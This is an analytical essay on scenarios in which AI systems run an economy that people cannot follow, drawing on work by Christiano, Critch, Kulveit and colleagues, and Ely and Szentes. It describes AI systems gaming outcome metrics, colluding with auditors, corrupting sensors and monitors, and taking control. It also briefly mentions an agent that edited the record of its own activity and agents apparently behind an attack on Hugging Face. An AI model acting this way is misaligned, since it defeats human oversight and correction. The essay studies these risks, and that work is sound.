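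Rajan suggested that the greatest danger might instead be AI systems that all behave alike, as users of portfolio insurance did in 1987. To see how likely this was, he asked three chatbots to rewrite "Mary Had a Little Lamb" more elegantly and got three different versions. This is weak evidence about markets, because models with different writing styles might still all sell when prices fall. He praised the paper for raising important concerns but thought policy changes needed more experience and debate.

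Central bankers were interested but not alarmed. Reuters reported that Boston Fed president Susan Collins thought papers describing such stark alternatives could help start a serious discussion. But she and others were more concerned with the near-term effects of AI. Some of Brunnermeier's proposals, such as larger central bank balance sheets, conflicted with the preferences of Federal Reserve chairman Kevin Warsh. In his speech at the symposium, Warsh was optimistic about AI and mainly asked how it would affect productivity and jobs.

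## Scenarios of an automated economy that nobody can follow

The loops Brunnermeier described at Jackson Hole concern finance. In the spring of 2021, two AI researchers had already published stories in which people lose track of a whole economy, including its factories, armies and laws. Although a story can't show that something will happen, it has to describe what happens at each stage, so readers can ask whether anything like it has happened before.

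### Judging by results

Paul Christiano's story begins with an economic boom in which AI systems run factories, warehouses and building sites, choose investments, and design drones for defence contractors. At first people can follow all this. They can ask why one factory design is better than another and understand the answer.

Then the answers become too complicated for people to follow. Nobody can say what the robots in a factory are doing or why. The case for an investment depends on strange predictions about the next six months, and nobody can picture a war between billions of drones. So people judge results instead of reasons. They trust an investment adviser if their balance goes up, a factory if customers like its products, and a defence system if American cities survive the war games.

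People have always judged some things by their results without understanding how they work, as doctors did with aspirin. But engineers train an AI system on the same results that people use to judge it. If it can get a good result either by doing the job or by making the job look done, the training rewards both.

In the story, one adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, where the balance rises until the client tries to withdraw it. A factory colludes with its auditors to report excellent sales that never happened. In a war game, the drones let the enemy capture a city because the drones can corrupt the messages coming out of it, so headquarters thinks all is well.

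### More sensors and more auditors

People can fix each of these problems. They penalise the adviser whenever someone later uncovers a fraud, correct the factory's figures, and check on the city by satellite. The systems then learn to make sure that nothing looks suspicious the following year either. People respond by auditing the auditors, putting cameras in the auditors' offices, and comparing many sensors to see whether any disagree.

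This is sensible, and it has worked in practice. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests because their software detected the tests and cleaned up the exhaust only while they were running. Researchers exposed this after measuring the exhaust on the road, a test the software had not been designed to fool.

In the story, the fixes work for years. When criminals start carrying out attacks with drones that nobody can trace, governments bring in surveillance and record-keeping too complicated for any official to understand. People keep the system because the attacks stop. They also judge treaties by whether anyone is dying.

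In these scenarios, AI systems eventually design and build the sensors, the links between them and the programs that audit them. A hundred cameras provide a hundred checks only if whatever corrupts one doesn't affect the others. In June 1980, American officers recognised a false alarm partly because different command posts were seeing different numbers. If the same AI systems run every camera, all the cameras may show the same false picture.

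AI can help people build better sensors only when they can already measure what makes a sensor better. Someone still has to think of the dangers that no existing sensor would detect. In Christiano's story, people have to do this, and they are too slow.

### When warnings become useless

For much of this time, people could still shut down the factories while experts worked out what the machines were doing. Governments don't, because a country that stopped alone would expect to become militarily irrelevant. People also live well, with beautiful new homes and better products, and they long ago got used to not understanding most of the world.

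For a while, watchdogs can explain why a particular change is dangerous, and people act on the warnings. Later, people can't tell real dangers from imaginary ones. AI systems trained to look for danger always find some, but can't demonstrate it in a way people understand. Other AI auditors say there is no problem. If people take a factory apart, they find parts whose purpose they can't work out.

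A watchdog's alarms are much more useful if people can check them. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 factories are dangerous, and that a watchdog flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the safe ones. It will flag 9 dangerous factories and about 500 safe ones. If engineers can inspect a factory and tell whether it is dangerous, they can find the nine by checking about 509. If they can't, people will soon ignore all the alarms, because more than 98% of them are false.

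The scenario ends with the machines taking over the sensors and permanently feeding them good news. No report ever shows a problem, even though the machines stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

A reader asked Christiano why a security program wouldn't expose the plan, since people would reward it for doing so. He replied that the plan would have to look harmless even after someone had pointed out every catch. This is a demanding assumption, because people would have to be unable to judge either the plan or any explanation of it. Christiano thought the story made the technical problem harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected.

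### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) tells several versions of a story in which competition between companies causes most of the harm. Companies buy software that advises managers, and then let it manage staff directly. Those that don't buy it fall behind. The most automated companies trade mainly with one another because they negotiate faster, until together they can supply all the materials, buildings, electricity and robots they need. Critch calls this network the production web.

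Governments gradually lose their means of intervening. The companies stop using banks, which are too slow, so auditors lose the payment records they relied on. Regulators can't easily bring a competition case, because the legal test is whether consumers are worse off and the companies are selling them cheap goods. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are doing harm, people depend on them for basic needs. The companies eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to survive.

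In one version the banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But some countries ask for less detail, attract the companies and grow rich. Stricter countries then relax their rules or lose importance, and the ending is the same. Critch compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. They get there no matter who leads, and anyone who wanders off catches up. If he is right, shutting down one company's system achieves little because another will take its place, so people would have to reduce the competition itself.

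He applies the same idea to war. Two countries threaten to destroy each other if their warning systems detect an attack, and one system malfunctions. Everybody dies, both in the version where a computer retaliates and in the version where people follow orders to retaliate.

Petrov's response to the Soviet false alarm is evidence against this part of the argument. Having a person carry out that step mattered because he could use knowledge the warning system didn't have.

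A commenter on the post doubted that companies always make the most efficient change. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to being served by machines. Either could slow automation, but Critch's argument requires only that companies automate eventually.

### Would an honest program warn its owners?

Christiano raised a different objection with Critch. If AI systems are aligned, meaning that they do what their owners actually want, a company's automated chief executive would foresee the danger and warn the board. Other companies' systems would do the same, and the boards could look for a way out together. Christiano couldn't see why shareholders would end up with nothing if every system was working for them.

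Critch replied that by this point the boards would have stopped holding the meetings. At first a board meets the program regularly to check that it is doing what the directors want. Then the directors notice that the meetings make the company slower than its rivals, so they tell the program to act without consulting them. It warns them that it will follow their wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead. Every board would like the others to stop delegating this way, but none dares to stop first.

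Christiano answered that a program that keeps its owners happy while drifting away from what they want is a standard example of misalignment. Critch thought alignment is a matter of degree and small failures add up. If a program has a 99.99% chance of making each decision the way its owners want, it will almost certainly get at least one of a million decisions wrong. But that is true of human managers too. Errors are dangerous if they push in the same direction and nobody corrects them, and regular meetings would be one way to catch them.

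Part of their disagreement is about how much companies lose by looking after people. Christiano thought the cost was tiny. Suppose that investors on average save 99% of their income and a more generous one saves 95%. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, he estimated, the generous investor's share of it will have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the share of income saved, the fall is actually smaller. The generous investor's wealth grows by a factor of

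10,000^(95/99) ≈ 6,900,

so his share falls by about 31%. This makes Christiano's point stronger.

Critch replied that companies which care only about production might cooperate better, because they all want the same simple thing. Christiano asked why a company competing for profit would help its rivals, and they didn't settle the question.

Christiano's argument about shareholders is stronger, since Critch never quite explains how programs that serve them could leave them with nothing. But boards could still lose their understanding in the way Critch describes, because directors can choose to know less if staying informed takes time. In July 2007 Charles Prince, the head of Citigroup, said of loans to finance company takeovers that his bank had to keep dancing as long as the music was playing. He knew the boom in those loans would end, and he lost his job within months of the remark.

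### The price of stopping alone

A country could respond to the production web by slowing down, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that countries which rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation may fall behind those that hand more power to AI. If only some countries hold back to protect their citizens' influence, the countries with the strongest economies may end up being those where citizens have the least influence.

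Stopping its use of AI would plausibly harm a country, but nobody has measured by how much. The harm would depend on how far ahead the country was, how long it stopped, and whether it stopped all uses of AI or only some. In Christiano's story, officials learn about this harm from AI forecasts they can't fully check. They know how to switch the machines off but not what would happen if they did, so in Brunnermeier's terms they don't understand the intervention.

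There is some historical support for both sides. In 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union, and it did not become militarily irrelevant, because it still had nuclear weapons. But the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly built an enormous programme to make them, as people who fear stopping alone would expect.

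In the discussion of Critch's story, the researcher Carl Shulman thought governments would probably agree to stop. His reasons were that only a few have enough power to matter and that they have avoided nuclear war so far. If they had honest AI advisers, he thought, those advisers would warn leaders that carrying on would kill them too. Critch put the chance that two or more cultures would race each other to extinction this century at 10% or more. Someone could hold both views, since a deal can be likely and still leave a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

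Another participant pointed out that leaders might trust an AI system in a military crisis because it had done well at other things. Danielsson and Uthemann have the same worry about financial authorities.

### Losing the levers that need no understanding

Kulveit and colleagues use the term gradual disempowerment for a slow loss of human influence that does not require machines to revolt. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. Workers receive about 60% of national income in the United States, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy. Governments depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials.

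This dependence gives people power they can use without much understanding. Workers can strike over a company's plans without knowing how its accounts work, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd without knowing any political theory. If AI does the work and the fighting, people lose this power and have to rely more on regulation and oversight, which require more understanding.

AI may be making oversight harder. A citizen can question a human official about a decision, but Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI systems' decisions may be too complex for people to review, or that reviewers will need more AI to help them. AI might also draft laws that people can't follow without its help, and run markets that are too fast and complicated for anyone to regulate well.

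They also describe how a workforce could lose skills before machines replace it. A bank that expects AI to assess loans in five years has little reason to train young loan officers now. If the AI arrives late or works badly, the bank will be short of experienced people. Unlike Bainbridge's plant operators, who lost their skills after automation, these loan officers would never have acquired them.

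The state might correct the economy, and public opinion might correct the state, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that these influences can also make things worse. Companies that profit from AI can lobby against rules and shape public opinion, which lets them grow and lobby more. Fixing one problem can also create another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays its citizens an income, people no longer go hungry, but they depend on the government, which no longer depends on them for taxes. If people also get their news and analysis from AI systems, they may find it harder to notice these changes.

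Their best historical example is the tobacco industry, which used its money for decades to influence governments and public attitudes. But many countries eventually restricted advertising, and smoking fell. Scientists could count the deaths and explain the cause to everyone else. The example shows that economic power can weaken the state's response for a long time, but that people can recover if they can still find out what is happening.

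### A market for machines that copy themselves

Ely and Szentes (2024) build an economic model of a similar worry in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*. They find that whether a market can contain harmful machines without a regulator depends on how well people can predict what each machine will do.

Each company in the model runs one machine, which uses electricity to make new machines and goods for people. The machine wears out after one round, so it has to make one copy of itself to keep the number of machines steady. Its software determines how many copies it makes before it starts on goods for people, and the copies inherit that software. People can't change the software, but they decide how much electricity the machine gets.

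Suppose a normal machine produces 3 units a round: one copy of itself and 2 units of goods. The goods together sell for $2, and the electricity costs $2. The company has to buy a machine but can sell the copy for the same price, so it breaks even.

Now suppose a software error creates a machine that makes 1.1 copies and only 1.9 units of goods. If it always gets the same amount of electricity, its descendants multiply by 1.1 each round while the normal machines only replace themselves. Even if it starts as one machine in a million, its descendants will be as numerous as the normal machines after about 145 rounds.

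**If people can predict every machine's behaviour,** each kind can have its own price, and buyers can value the faulty machine and its copies at nothing. A company running the faulty machine then earns $1.90 from goods but pays $2 for electricity, so it cuts the electricity and the machine can't multiply. No official has to intervene, which is how Hayek thought prices should work. But transparency doesn't guarantee this outcome, because the faulty machines would still spread if buyers paid the same price for every machine despite knowing the difference.

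**If people can't tell machines apart,** every machine has the same price and gets the same electricity. Faulty machines spread, and then machines that copy themselves even more replace them. The only stable outcome is that machines produce only machines and people get no goods.

Ely and Szentes prove that in the case in between, where people measure each machine's behaviour with some error, the only stable outcome is still the one with no goods for people, however small the errors are. This is the most surprising result, because one might expect good measurements to give nearly the same outcome as perfect ones.

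To see why, suppose that measurements of the number of copies can be off by up to 0.1 in either direction, and that the likelihood of an error falls steadily to zero at that limit. A normal machine never measures above 1.1, so people destroy all the copies of any machine that does:

| Copies a machine makes | Chance that people catch it | Average copies that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0% | 1.000 |
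| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.919 |
| 1.10 | 50% | 0.550 |

People contain the machines that are badly wrong but not the one that is slightly wrong. In general, if a machine makes *h* copies and G gives the probability that a measurement error is no larger than a stated size, the average number that survive is

h × G(1 + a − h),

where *a* is the largest possible error. As *h* gets closer to 1, the chance of being caught shrinks much faster than the advantage from making extra copies. Some small fault therefore always pays.

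### How much the model proves

The proof doesn't establish how long this takes. In the example, machines that make 1.01 copies need about 2,800 rounds to grow from one in a million to as many as the normal ones. If measurements were ten times as precise, the fastest-spreading fault would need about 276,000 rounds. Imperfect monitoring could therefore give people a great deal of time, even if it never changes the model's final outcome.

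The result also depends on the largest measurement errors being very rare. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, people would have a 5% chance of catching the machine that makes 1.01 copies. It would then leave an average of only 0.96 surviving copies, so its descendants would die out.

The most important assumption is that machines pass on their own software and people can't replace it. If a company could install a clean copy of the original program on each new machine, faults wouldn't accumulate. AI companies increasingly use AI to build new AI, which is the kind of copying Ely and Szentes have in mind, but people can also test a new system and discard it. The model also has no government that could ban or tax a type of machine.

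Ely and Szentes show that markets can't be relied on to remove harmful systems that people can't fully predict, but they don't show that real systems will behave as the ones in their model do. Their model reveals a gap in Hayek's argument, because a tin buyer can ignore why tin is scarce but still has to know that he is buying tin.

### Time to respond

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an informal reply to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that a slow loss of control is less worrying than a sudden one because people would see the early stages, learn how the process works, and respond better than they could today. They could also use AI to help, and if everyone were about to lose out, they would all have a strong reason to prevent it.

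This is a good reply to the claim that people will drift into disaster without noticing. It works less well against Christiano's story, in which people have years to respond but every measure they can see is improving. Time helps if people can recognise the problem and agree on what to do. British authorities had years to deal with the pension funds' borrowing before 2022, but none of them had complete information about it.

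*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions whether giving decisions to AI is bad. It argues that people can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that an aligned AI that handled complicated problems better could "increase our effective control", so refusing its help could be a serious mistake. It compares letting people make major decisions once AI is much more capable to letting a ten-year-old make them.

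This makes sense if control means getting the results one wants. A minister who can't follow a power grid may have more control over it with a good AI adviser than without one. But she also has to be able to find out whether the adviser is wrong. She can do this without understanding all its reasoning if she has other advisers, independent measurements and a way to manage without it. If she has none of these, she is relying on the adviser's alignment, which is in doubt.

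The reply also argues that delegating work doesn't have to mean losing wealth or power. People would still own companies and shares, and they could tax whatever AI systems earned. Competition gives them a reason to let AI manage their money, but no obvious reason to give it away. Even if most people lost influence, those running governments and AI companies would probably keep theirs. The author guesses that everyone losing power even though AI is aligned is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

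If a few people understood their AI systems, they could still intervene, though perhaps not on behalf of everyone else. The danger would then resemble an ordinary struggle for power more than an economy that nobody can follow.

The reply also offers a version of the scenario that its author finds more convincing. People may prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down distant dangers. Some companies would still sell truthful systems, but most customers would take those systems' warnings as an insult and ignore research showing that the systems they used were less reliable. Warnings could then fail even if people were able to understand them, whereas Christiano assumes that nobody can.

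### Which steps have happened

People already use AI systems they can't fully explain, and they judge them largely by results. Many financial firms in the 2024 British survey only partly understood their AI but rarely let it make decisions entirely on its own, so most were not yet in the position of Critch's boards. AI systems have also made their own records look better than they should, as the agent that edited the record of its earlier activity did.

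Some evidence suggests that competition weakens oversight. Before the 2008 crisis, rating agencies that earned much of their income from complex bonds had little reason to examine them more closely. But companies and governments have also tightened oversight after failures, as British regulators did by requiring pension funds to hold larger reserves. Critch has to assume that the pressure to relax oversight usually outweighs the pressure to tighten it, but his story doesn't show that.

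There are examples of the mutual reinforcement that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but nobody has measured it. They suggest tracking indicators such as the complexity of laws and the share of major company decisions that AI makes. These could show whether people's influence is falling, although people may still understand a complicated law. No network of companies can yet run without human workers, so the final stages of the production web are still hypothetical.

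Christiano's ending depends on the claim that people could lose the ability to tell whether anything bad has happened at all, and this is the step with the least support. Investigators never explained the Treasury flash rally of 2014, but nobody doubted that it had happened. OpenAI did realise that its own agents were probably responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, though too late to stop it.
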